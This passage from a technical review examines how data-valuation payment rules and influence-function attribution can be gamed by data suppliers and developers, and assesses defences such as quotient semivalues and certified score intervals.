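The rule changes what owners earn even when nobody cheats. If A has two indispensable points and B has one, A now receives 2/3. Payments therefore depend on how the data is divided into points, which can be arbitrary. A publisher might submit a book as one text or as 300 passages, and the rule's guarantee assumes that this choice has already been made.

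Calculating a group's value exactly would require training on every subset of the data. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this work by noticing that a subset's weight in that value depends only on its size and on how many of the group's points it contains. A random subset usually contains roughly the group's proportional share. For large subsets, they therefore only need to sample some with about that share and measure how performance changes when one of the group's points replaces a point from outside the group.

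For a group that holds a fixed share of $n$ points, the number of performance measurements the algorithm needs grows in proportion to $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Guaranteeing the same accuracy by estimating each point separately and adding the results would take a number that grows with $n^2$. The algorithm still makes at least two measurements for almost every subset size. For the 28,000 pieces in the music study by Deng and colleagues, that would mean about 56,000 training runs, unless the platform could estimate performance without retraining.

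Lee and colleagues tried the rule on royalties for an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then split Google's and Sprite's images into two groups each, one of 20 and one of 10. Under the ordinary group Shapley value, both brands' shares rose, and they received more than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Under the faithful version, the shares were stable.

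Grouping can also change a result when nobody is seeking payment. Lee and colleagues divided 442 diabetes patients into groups by different combinations of sex, age and body mass index, then added up the group values by age. Under the ordinary rule, the young, middle-aged or old could each come out as the most valuable group for training, depending on the division, so an analyst could pick the division that gives the preferred answer. Under the faithful rule, the young ranked first every time.

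### Banzhaf values

Changing how a payment rule weights a participant's contributions when averaging them can also alter the incentive to split data. The Shapley value is a semivalue, which means it averages a participant's contributions to combinations of the other participants, using weights that depend only on the size of the combination. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue that weights all combinations equally.

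Wang and Jia proposed using the Banzhaf value for data in *Data Banzhaf* (2022) because performance measurements are noisy, and repeating the same training run can give a different accuracy. The Shapley value puts more weight on some combinations of data points than on others, so errors in the heavily weighted ones can change it a lot. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. The safety margin is roughly the amount of noise a semivalue can tolerate before two points with clearly different values could swap ranks.

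The Banzhaf value has some resistance to splitting, although the proof doesn't cover owners who change the set of participants. When A splits in the square-root example, its two names have a combined Banzhaf value of 1.00, the same as before. Any split into two leaves the combined value unchanged, but in the all-or-nothing example of Burnat and Davidson, splitting into three or more names lowers it.

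Banzhaf values, however, needn't add up to the money available. After the split, B's value drops to 0.87, so the values sum to 1.87 instead of 2. If the market scales them up to pay out the full 2, A gets 1.07 and B gets 0.93, and splitting is profitable again. Burnat and Davidson also warn that rescaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain. The Banzhaf value is also linear, so a client can inflate it by misreporting during the valuation runs.

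### Copies and paraphrases

Valuing points individually stops an owner from gaining by splitting, but it gives an owner a reason to submit more points. Suppose performance is the square root of the number of different points, and A submits each of its two points twice. The copies add nothing to the model. But each of A's points now counts as present once either copy is added, so more of A's points tend to be present when B's are added, and B's contribute less. The sum of the individual Shapley values rises to 1.13 for A and falls to 0.87 for B.

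A third party can exploit this without owning any data. If C submits copies of both of B's points, B and C get 0.57 each, and A gets 0.87. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest removing duplicates first, but they describe a general defence against both copying and splitting as an open problem.

Burnat and Davidson build the removal of duplicates into the payment rule. Their quotient semivalue pays for clusters of equivalent data in five steps:

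1. The market decides for each pair of submitted items whether they count as the same. It may compare file fingerprints, measure how similar the items' embeddings are (the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents them), or consult records of origin.
2. It links every matching pair. Items that are connected, directly or through a chain of links, form a cluster.
3. It replaces each cluster with a standard representative, such as a single copy, so that ten copies don't count ten times in the training runs used for valuation.
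4. It computes a semivalue $\varphi_k$ for each cluster $k$, by training on combinations of clusters.
5. It divides each cluster's value among the accounts that submitted something in it.

If account $i$ has the share $a_{i,k}$ of cluster $k$, its payment is

$$p_i=\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k$$

When A submits its points twice, the four copies form two clusters. There are again four clusters in total, each worth 0.50, so A's value returns to 1.00.

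C's theft is harder to correct. B's points and C's copies share two clusters with a total value of 1.00. If each account gets an equal share, B and C receive 0.50 each. The rule has restored A's payment, but B gets even less than the 0.57 it had before, and C is still paid for copied data. As Burnat and Davidson point out, no one can tell who owns what from the submitted data and account names alone. For cases where reliable records show which item came first, they refer to another variant, the Priority-aware Shapley Value.

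### What the quotient rule guarantees and how it performed

Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation gains exactly nothing under two conditions. It must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the attacker's accounts must together receive the same share of every cluster as its single account did. When the conditions hold only approximately, they bound the gain by the sum of four errors:

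- the extra share that the attacker's accounts obtain within a cluster
- the value of copies that escape into clusters of their own
- changes in the values of the original clusters
- errors in estimating all these values

The bound applies only if the attacker's original clusters remain separate. A market would have to know the true clusters to calculate it, so it is most useful for showing where to look for leaks.

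The main experiment used simulated data from eight providers with 60 examples each. The table gives the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what it would earn honestly, so 1.00 means the attack gains nothing.

| Attack | Shapley value of accounts | Banzhaf value of accounts, not rescaled | Quotient Shapley, similarity evidence | Quotient Shapley, true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
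| Splitting, with exact copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splitting, with near copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The quotient rule removes the gain from copying data but not the gain from splitting it across accounts, because the separate parts don't resemble one another. A market would need other evidence, such as identity checks or licence records, to connect the accounts.

This failure seems to result from how the experiments form clusters. Four honest providers with a total of 200 examples make four clusters, and splitting one provider into three makes six. So the clusters are whole accounts, which the market merges if they contain similar examples. If each distinct example had its own cluster, a plain split would change nothing, and the rule would amount to applying the Faithful Group Shapley Value after removing duplicates. Burnat and Davidson describe this combination but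 didn't test it, and they warn that valuation requires much more computation when most examples are unique.

They tested the rule on real text and photographs, comparing items by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. On news articles, near copies multiplied the attacker's payment by 1.72 under the ordinary Shapley value. The multiple fell to 1.00 when the similarity threshold for treating items as the same was 0.90 or lower. At thresholds of 0.95 or higher, the rule failed to match the copies to the originals, and the multiple was 1.78.

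The results on photographs are weaker evidence of protection because there was little to protect against. Under the ordinary Shapley value, near copies gained only 7% on CIFAR-10 and nothing on STL-10, the one collection that Burnat and Davidson held out to test their method for choosing the threshold. A bad threshold still did damage on STL-10, where the attacker's payment doubled when the market counted photographs as the same at a similarity of 0.65.

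The near copies in these experiments are embeddings with random noise added. A real paraphrase may move an embedding much further than the noise does, so the experiments don't show how well the rule would detect a supplier that rewrites articles with a language model.

Wrong merges do more harm than missed copies. In one simulation, ordinary Shapley payments gave the attacker 1.71 times its honest payment. Under the quotient rule, missing 40% of the true links raised this ratio only to 1.13, but adding false links between 40% of unrelated pairs raised it to 2.46, which is worse than having no defence. If a cluster wrongly combines an attacker's account with an honest one, equal sharing gives each half of the payment, but the attacker can take two thirds by using two names. Dividing the payment according to the number of distinct examples each account owns lowered the ratio from 1.80 to 1.38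 with 20% false links.

### Matching rules to attacks

| What the participant does | Rule that answers it | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Splits its data among accounts | Faithful Group Shapley Value | A fixed division into data points, and many training runs |
| Submits copies or variants of its own data | Quotient semivalue | Accurate detection of copies, and few false matches |
| Copies someone else's data | None of these rules by itself | Reliable records of who had the data first |
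| Misreports data during valuation runs | Truth-Shapley | Valuation by a rule that rewards honest reporting |
| Generates data for classes it lacks | No tested rule | – |

The Banzhaf value isn't in the table because it is built for noisy measurements, and its resistance to splitting depends on how the market pays out.

The client that generates missing data is hard to deal with because its data may improve the model, and every rule in the table rewards improvement. If the generator is public, the server could also run it and add synthetic pictures of every class to the training data before measuring anyone's contribution. The client would then gain little by generating the same kind of picture. Clients with real pictures of rare classes would also lose part of their payment, to the extent that synthetic pictures can replace theirs.

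## How estimation error in deep networks makes manipulation cheaper

The attacks described so far change the scores that honest training gives. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one best solution, so honest training gives one set of influence scores. But two honest training runs of a deep network can give different scores, and so can two honest calculations on the same network. Whoever controls the training or the calculation can choose among these results, and an auditor has trouble telling a deliberate shift from an accidental one.

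### Early tests on small networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers. To measure a flower's true influence, they removed it from the training data and trained the finished network for another 7,500 steps. They then compared the measured changes in the loss on a test flower with those the influence function predicted.

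For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay it was 0.51, and the Hessian had no inverse until damping of 0.001 was added. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it eight layers deep also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with an approximation made little further difference.

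The exact values of these correlations are uncertain because they cover only one test flower, the one with the highest loss, and the most influential sixth of the training flowers, which is at most 25 points. On ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that retraining itself gave noisy results, so there is no reliable ground truth to compare the scores with. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined such experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because they considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

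### What the formula estimates in a deep network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch isn't error. They traced it to five sources and measured each on tasks from regression to language modelling.

One source of estimation error is the starting point for retraining. Take a linear model with two weights and two training examples: P has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, and Q has input $(0,1)$ and target 1. Training fits both with weights $(1,1)$. Without Q, any value of the second weight fits the data, so gradient descent leaves that weight where it started. Retraining from zero gives $(1,0)$, and the prediction for Q's input falls from 1 to 0. Retraining from $(1,1)$ instead changes nothing. The influence function also predicts no change, because the gradient of Q's loss is zero once the model fits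 Q. A network with more weights than training examples has many directions in weight space that the data don't determine, and the random seed sets the starting point along each of them.

This can't explain the low correlations on Iris, where Basu and colleagues continued from the trained weights. Damping may partly explain them. It adds $\lambda$ to the Hessian, which is equivalent to adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$ to the loss for moving away from the trained weights. With $\lambda=0.1$, damping leaves 91% of the predicted movement along a direction of curvature 1, but only 9% along a direction of curvature 0.01. $\lambda$ therefore determines how much the flat directions count in the ranking.

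Another source of error is that training large networks usually stops before reaching a minimum. Retraining without an example then also gives the network more time to fit the remaining examples, and much of the measured change comes from this extra training. Bae and colleagues regard this as a flaw in using retraining as a benchmark, because the effect of extra training should not be attributed to the removed example.

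The remaining two sources are genuine approximation errors. The formula assumes a linear response where the true one is curved, and the solver only approximates the inverse Hessian. For most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three differences. The solver may still add noise, however. Jungyeon Koh (not the Koh of Koh and Liang), Lyu and colleagues report in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2024) that estimating the Hessian from a small random sample of the training data often gives very inconsistent scores. In their test on CIFAR-10, a sample of 900 images chosen using the network's own predictions matched the best result of random sampling, which needed 1,300.

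Bae and colleagues also identified a question that the damped formula answers well. Let $\theta_s$ be the weights at which training stopped. Instead of retraining without the example $z$, look for the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_s)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

with $\epsilon=1/n$. Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from its value at $\theta_s$. For a squared-error loss it is half the squared difference. The model has to get worse at $z$ while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. The solution, as a function of $\epsilon$, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

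At $\epsilon=0$ the minimum is $\theta_s$, whether or not training converged, because any movement makes the penalties positive. The curvature there is $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that has no negative curvature for the usual losses. The influence formula with $G+\lambda I$ in place of the Hessian therefore gives the exact rate at which the solution starts to move, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for large language models.

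The PBRF gives debugging a sound basis, but it starts from whatever weights the developer supplies, so an auditor who checked manipulated scores against it would find the manipulated ranking correct. In the one-parameter example, the manipulated model predicts 5 and the test number is 4. Under the PBRF without damping, removing the training number 6 moves the prediction from 5 to 4.99, closer to 4, so the 6 counts as harmful, although it helps the honest model. Comparing the scores with honest retraining would expose the manipulation, but on deep networks honest scores often fail that comparison too.

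### Recent tests on language models

Later studies have focused less on whether the scores match retraining example by example and more on whether they pick out training data that matter. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained other models on the same data with some sentences removed. For grammar, they removed the sentences that contained the construction being tested, and for facts, they removed the supporting sentences for all the tested facts at once. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed.

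The results varied widely by subject. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the highest share was 30%, although a plain keyword search found such sentences every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the misses were still related to the question. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

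The low figure for facts partly reflects the difficulty of the test. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points, so the models could evidently learn most of them from other text. But the low figure matters to anyone who inspects a ranking, because a planted sentence wouldn't look out of place there. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its parts, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one.

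The method of approximating the Hessian also mattered. K-FAC, which builds a compact approximation for each layer, worked best on all four grammatical constructions, while TrackStar, which uses correlations between gradients, worked best on facts. Leaving out the Hessian was consistently worst. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so their figures don't show how much the lists would change between runs.

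The strongest evidence for influence scores comes from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters that differed only in their initial weights. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside sentences containing the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data) and retrained. In all 75 comparisons, accuracy fell further than when they removed similar random sentences. The extra loss, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

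The checks used 270 retrained models. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3, so the scores had identified sentences that helped mainly with that phenomenon. Losses tended to be largest where the models were already weak. A payment rule would need scores that predict the size of an effect, and Dai and colleagues caution that their test doesn't show this.

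In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found removal much less effective when they fine-tuned four open-weight language models. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the model's willingness to decline unanswerable questions, then deleted or double-weighted 2.5% of them. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour far more than rewriting answers in random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of changing an example's weight. Both groups altered about the same share of the data, so that share alone doesn't explain why removal worked in only one study. Removal may work differently when training from scratch than when fine-tuning a finished model.

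### How much an honest score can vary

A developer controls the order of training images, which can change their influence scores. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

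Panda and colleagues also point out that randomness in training can leave the correct order undefined. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal. Someone who trains once will usually see a gain only from the first deletion, but the second helps more if they train many times and keep the best model.

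The f-INE method measures how easily one could distinguish training with an example from training without it. During a single training run, it repeatedly compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of random batches, some that include the training example and some that leave it out. The score is the separation between these two sets of comparisons, in standard deviations.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on data containing 50 slanted answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. For Biden, f-INE placed more than 60% of the slanted answers in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, the gradient-direction method. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between runs, relative to their average size. That figure comes from three seeds and may overstate f-INE's stability. The algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the largest separation,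 which tends to push scores away from zero. This raises their average size and so makes the relative variation look smaller.

Other differences arise after training. Analysts often save computation by using gradients from only some of a language model's layers. Vitel and Chhabra (*First is Not Really Better Than Last*, 2025) put wrong labels into eight language datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. On Mistral 7B, test accuracy was 10–15% higher when the scores came from the best layers than when they came from the worst. Scores from early, middle and late layers were only weakly correlated.

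Earlier work recommended computing influence scores from the embedding layers at the start of the network, while Vitel and Chhabra favour attention layers in the middle. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random. How the scores were combined across layers and test examples also mattered. Replacing averaging with voting moved TracIn scores from Mistral's final layer from twelfth to first among the combinations of method and layer compared.

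### Choosing among honest results

An auditor can reasonably object only to a shift that is larger than honest variation. Suppose that a vendor's share of the payment averages 10% across honest training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An auditor who retrains the network and gets 9% can't conclude much from a developer's report of 12%. To avoid accusing honest developers, the auditor might object only above two standard deviations, or 14%. (TCAV scores raise the same difficulty, because they vary with the random photographs in the probe set.)

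A developer who wants to favour the vendor can train 20 models with different seeds and release the one that earns the vendor the most. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the vendor 13.7%. The best run will exceed 14% in about 37% of such searches, and the developer can then release the highest run below 14%.

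The chosen model comes from ordinary training rather than an attack in the usual sense, so there is no reason to expect lower accuracy or poor calibration. Unlike in the retraining attack, its training log is genuine, and only the records of the other 19 runs would reveal the selection.

Selecting among runs can't move a score much beyond its natural spread. Going from 20 runs to 100 raises the average gain only from 1.87 to 2.51 standard deviations. Selection also works best for a single goal, since a developer who wants to raise four independent scores equally gains only about 0.93 standard deviations on each from 20 runs. Lifting an ordinary image to first place among 50,000 would usually still require the retraining attack, though starting from a favourable seed might reduce the loss of accuracy.

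Training a large language model 20 times would be far too expensive for this purpose, but many settings can be changed without training again.

| Choice | What another attempt requires | Evidence that the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed or data order | Another training run | Swapping two images changed a score greatly (Panda and colleagues) |
| Data sample for the Hessian | Another Hessian estimate | Small random samples gave inconsistent scores (Koh and colleagues) |
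| Damping | Another inverse-Hessian calculation | It changes how much flat directions count |
| Layers | Gradients from other layers | Weak correlation between early, middle and late layers (Vitel and Chhabra) |
| Way of combining scores | Adding up existing scores differently | Voting moved one combination from twelfth to first (Vitel and Chhabra) |
| Version of the Fisher matrix, which replaces the Hessian | Another Hessian estimate | Almost no effect: rank correlation of 0.998 (Dai and colleagues) |

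The last row comes from a preliminary check on one phenomenon, in which the two versions shared 97% of their top 60,000 sentences. So not every technical choice lets a manipulator change the ranking much. But the six parts of a model, three influence methods and three ways of combining scores in Vitel and Chhabra's work already allow 54 rankings of the same training data. The figure of 1.87 doesn't apply to a search through these settings, because they aren't independent random draws. Related settings may give nearly the same ranking, while a change of layer can shift it systematically by more than a new seed would. The developer can also defend many of these choices by citing published research.

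### What limits the manipulator

Estimation error helps only manipulators who can see several results and choose one. A vendor using the Shadow Attack cannot do this because it must submit its altered samples before the developer trains, so the error makes manipulation harder. Suppose a sample sits exactly at the threshold for payment and so has a 50% chance of earning money. An alteration that raises its score by one standard deviation of the error raises that chance to 84%. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the same alteration would raise the chance only to 69%.

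Averaging over runs reduces the noise. With 25 independent runs, the standard deviation falls to a fifth, and a developer who wanted the best of 20 such averages would need 500 runs to gain 0.37 times the original standard deviation. Averaging helps less when the developer chooses which runs to include. A developer who trains 20 models and submits the best five for averaging still gains 1.21 times the original standard deviation.

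The auditor could prevent this by drawing the seeds and data order at random after the developer has committed to the training data, and by fixing the other settings in advance. Some settings can follow a rule. For example, Dai and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by an unsuitable layer. Where retraining takes too much compute to repeat, the auditor has to rely on an estimate of the spread or, if a method can supply one, a guaranteed range for each score.

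Scores for large groups should be steadier than scores for single examples. If a vendor has 100 examples with independent errors, the error in their average is a tenth as large as the error in one score. The examples share a training run and probably some errors, so the actual improvement will be smaller. The agreement across all five of Dai and colleagues' models supports paying for groups, but their test showed only that a group of 60,000 sentences mattered as a whole. Two models could pass the same test while relying on partly different sentences. In that case, the division of money between suppliers would still depend on the seed.

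None of these studies measures how the difficulty of manipulation changes with the amount of noise. The claim that noise makes manipulation easier for a developer rests on the arithmetic of selection and on evidence that scores vary. This would be easy to test on networks as small as those that Basu and colleagues trained on Iris. One could train 20 models without manipulation, record how far a target's rank varies, and then measure the smallest loss of accuracy with which the retraining attack can move the target outside that range. Repeating this at different widths, with and without weight decay, would show whether that loss shrinks as the estimates get worse.

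## Guaranteed ranges for influence scores

An auditor who can't retrain a network many times could use a guaranteed range for each influence score instead. For instance, an example's score might be proven to lie between 2.6 and 3.4 for every dataset close enough to the real one. If two examples' ranges don't overlap, no change to the data within that limit can swap them in the ranking. Shihao Li, Jiachen Li and Chen proposed such ranges in December 2025, in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*.

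They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance. A dataset of 100 numbers can be thought of as 100 equal piles of sand, each holding a hundredth of the total. The Wasserstein distance to another dataset is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. Changing a single 6 into an 8 moves a hundredth of the sand by 2, so the distance is 0.02. Raising every number by 0.02 gives the same distance. A limit on this distance, called the radius $\epsilon$, therefore allows large changes to a few examples or tiny changes to all of them.

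### The interval for convex models

The one-parameter example from earlier shows how to turn a radius into a range of scores. The model predicts the average of its training numbers, which is 3, and the test number is 4. The training number 6 has a score of $(3-4)(3-6)=3$, where high scores mean helpful. If the radius is $\epsilon$, the average can move by at most $\epsilon$. The score changes at a rate of 4 as the average moves, so its range is roughly $3\pm4\epsilon$.

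For models with many parameters, Li and colleagues calculate a sensitivity $S(z)$, the rate at which the score changes when the training data shift slightly towards an example $z$. Apart from its sign, which depends on the convention for scores, it is

$$S(z)=u^\top(H_z-H)\,v\;+\;w^\top H_{\text{test}}\,v+u^\top H_i\,w$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the gradients for the test example, the training example and $z$, each multiplied by $H^{-1}$. $H_z$, $H_{\text{test}}$ and $H_i$ are the second derivatives of the loss on $z$, the test example and the training example alone. The first term appears because more weight on $z$ changes the Hessian. The other two appear because it also moves the parameters, which changes the gradients of the test and training examples. The interval is then

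$$\text{score}\;\pm\;\epsilon L_S$$

where $L_S$ is the fastest rate at which $S(z)$ changes as $z$ moves. In the one-parameter example the Hessian is always 1, so the first term is zero and the other two give $L_S=4$.

Deleting an example is also a small shift, because its weight moves to the remaining examples. If all 100 numbers lie between 0 and 10, deleting one shifts the data by at most 0.1, and the interval at that radius runs from 2.6 to 3.4. Recalculating the score of the 6 without the 6 in the training data gives 3.12, which is within that interval.

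The interval is a first-order approximation, so it can miss part of the true range. At a radius of 0.5, the interval is 1 to 5, but the true range is 1.25 to 5.25. Li and colleagues state that the error shrinks with $\epsilon^2$, which makes it negligible at a small enough radius.

That claim holds for squared-error loss but generally fails for logistic regression, because the formula leaves out how the Hessian of the whole training loss usually changes with the parameters. For example, a logistic model with no features gives every example the same probability of a positive label. If 20% of the training labels are positive, that probability is 20%, and a positive training example scores 4 on a positive test example. If changing a label counts as a distance of 1, the formula gives a range of 3.8 to 4.2 at a radius of 0.02. But changing 2% of the labels can lower the score to 3.55 or raise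 it to 4.56. This omission has the same kind of effect as the missing gradient terms that the paper criticises in earlier work. The missing term here is a third derivative of the loss and is easy to add.

The algorithm also differs from the theorem. The theorem needs the maximum rate of change in $S(z)$ over all possible examples, but the algorithm computes it only over pairs of training examples. The result may be lower than the true maximum, so the computed intervals may be too narrow.

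### TRAK and the problem of small eigenvalues

In a deep network, a small change in the data can lead training to a different minimum, and derivatives at the old minimum can't predict that jump. Li and colleagues therefore switch to TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear model. *TRAK* (2023) computes scores in four steps:

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. The gradient of the output then serves as a list of features $\phi(z)$ for each example.
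2. Multiply the features by a random matrix, which shortens the list while roughly preserving dot products.
3. Apply a formula that estimates the effect of leaving out one example in a linear model.
4. Average over several trained networks.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* traces most of TRAK's error to the first two steps and finds that the leave-one-out formula adds little more. Its main theorems assume more training examples than parameters.

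Li and colleagues use a simplified score,

$$\tau=\phi_{\text{test}}^\top Q^{-1}\phi_i,\qquad Q=\frac1n\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^\top+\lambda I$$

where $Q$ records how much the features vary in each direction, and $\lambda$ is damping. Dividing by $Q$ gives extra weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. A small step along such a direction can therefore change the score enormously, which the paper calls spectral amplification. A guarantee has to allow for the worst possible step, so the interval becomes too wide to be useful.

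The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final linear layer (5,130 parameters) fine-tuned. The largest eigenvalue of $Q$ was 271,000 times the smallest, and the reported amplification was 10,000.

The amplification of 10,000 mostly reflects the choice of damping. With the usual classification loss, adding the same amount to all ten class outputs doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradients have no variation in 513 of the 5,130 directions, and damping alone determines the eigenvalues there. Li and colleagues set the damping to 0.0001, and one divided by 0.0001 is 10,000. With a tenth of that damping, the amplification would have been 100,000 for the same network and data.

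### Measuring distance in the model's own features

Their remedy is to change how they measure distance between examples. The "natural" distance divides a step in each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction:

$$d(z,z')=\sqrt{(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))^\top Q^{-1}(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))}$$

Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so $Q$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. A training example and a test example both have features $(1,\,0.1)$, so the score is $1\times1/1+0.1\times0.1/0.01=2$. We then move the training example by 0.1 along one feature at a time.

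| New features | New score | Ordinary distance | Natural distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.1) | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.2) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The two steps have the same ordinary length, but the second changes the score ten times as much as the first. The second step is also ten times as long in natural distance, so the change per unit of natural distance is 1 for both steps.

In the actual method, the training and test examples stay where they are and $Q$ changes as the rest of the data shift. The same inverse causes the same problem, and natural distance corrects it in the same way. The interval, called Natural W-TRAK, becomes

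$$\tau\;\pm\;\epsilon\cdot2\sqrt{SI(z_{\text{test}})}\,\sqrt{SI(z_i)}\;R$$

Here $SI(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$ is the self-influence of $z$, and $R$ is the square root of the largest self-influence in the training set. Apart from a factor of $n$, self-influence is the leverage from the earlier regression formula, so unusual examples get wide intervals. Li and colleagues say that self-influence equals the constant that governs stability, but their theorem only gives an upper limit proportional to the square root of self-influence. Because $R$ is a factor in the width of every interval, one extreme training example widens the intervals of all the others.

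### What the CIFAR-10 results certify

With natural distance, 68.7% of ranking pairs had intervals that didn't overlap, compared with none for ordinary distance. The worst-case sensitivity fell 76-fold, from 77.1 million to 1.01 million. Li and colleagues say these are, to their knowledge, the first useful certified bounds for neural network attribution. But they trained only the last layer, so the model is a linear classifier on fixed features, like the ones Yadav and colleagues attacked. The method holds the network's weights fixed while the data shift, so it would not cover retraining a whole network on the shifted data.

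The comparison between 0% and 68.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because a radius of 0.1 allows different changes under the two distances. In the two-feature example, an ordinary radius of 0.1 lets the second feature move by 0.1, while a natural radius of 0.1 lets it move by only 0.01. The natural radius has to be 1 to cover every step that the ordinary radius covers. The range for the score is then $2\pm1.41$, which is wider than the $2\pm1.00$ from ordinary distance.

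The same holds for the CIFAR-10 network. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001, so the natural radius would have to be 100 times the ordinary one to cover the same changes. Sensitivity is only 76 times lower, so the intervals would be about 1.3 times as wide as with ordinary distance. The intervals under natural distance are narrow because it rules out shifts in directions where the data hardly vary. That assumption is reasonable for accidental changes, such as collecting the photographs in a different month, but poor for an adversary who can look for those directions.

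The paper's text doesn't give the radius behind the 68.7%, but the formula limits it. A score can't be larger than $\sqrt{SI(z_{\text{test}})}\sqrt{SI(z_i)}$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/(2R)$, the interval extends at least that far on each side of the score, so all the intervals contain zero and overlap. The reported sensitivity implies that $R$ is at least 71, so the radius is below 0.007. Moving one of the 50,000 training images by a distance of $R$ uses up at least 0.0014 of that radius. The certified rankings can therefore withstand moving at most about five images that far.

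(This calculation leaves out test images that are very unlike the training data. Their self-influence can be enormous, and the algorithm caps it at twice the largest value in the training set. Li and colleagues call the cap conservative, but it makes the intervals narrower than the theorem requires.)

The only baseline was the same method with ordinary distance, and the gain over it was also erratic. The theory predicts that sensitivity should fall by a factor of about 500 for this network, but a smaller experiment with 5,000 images gave a factor of 3,015, even though the spread of eigenvalues was similar.

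Self-influence did better at finding wrong labels. Li and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. The AUROC was 0.970, meaning a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher self-influence than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97% of the time. The top fifth of the list contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. TracIn found more than 80% in the same share of its list, though with a different network. The top fifth also contained about 5,300 correctly labelled images, so discarding it would remove more correctly labelled images than mislabelled ones.

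The theory of stability probably contributes little to the result. The implementation uses gradients of the loss as features, and these are large whenever the model's prediction differs from the label. Sorting the images by their loss might work nearly as well, but the paper doesn't compare its method with other detectors.

### Altered samples and altered models

The guarantee covers changes to the other training data while the example being scored stays fixed. A vendor who uses the Outlier Attack changes its own example, so the auditor computes a range for the altered example's score. That range may be correct, but it doesn't show what score the original photograph would have received.

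Worse, the formula can certify a manipulated model's false score. In the one-parameter example, the manipulated model that predicts 5 gives the training number 6 a false score of $-1$. At that prediction, the two gradient terms in $S(z)$ cancel, so the interval is $-1\pm0$ at every radius.

The manipulated model isn't at the minimum of its training loss, and an auditor with the training data can detect this in one pass by averaging the training gradients. The average is 0 for the unmanipulated model and 2 for the manipulated one. This check works well for logistic regression but is less useful for deep networks, which are seldom at a minimum anyway.

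Natural distance gives the developer another advantage, because the developer's own network supplies the features. A change to a photograph that is nearly invisible to a person can shift those features enough to fall outside the radius. If the auditor measured distance with its own network instead, some small eigenvalues would inflate the intervals again, because natural distance works by using the same $Q$ as the score.

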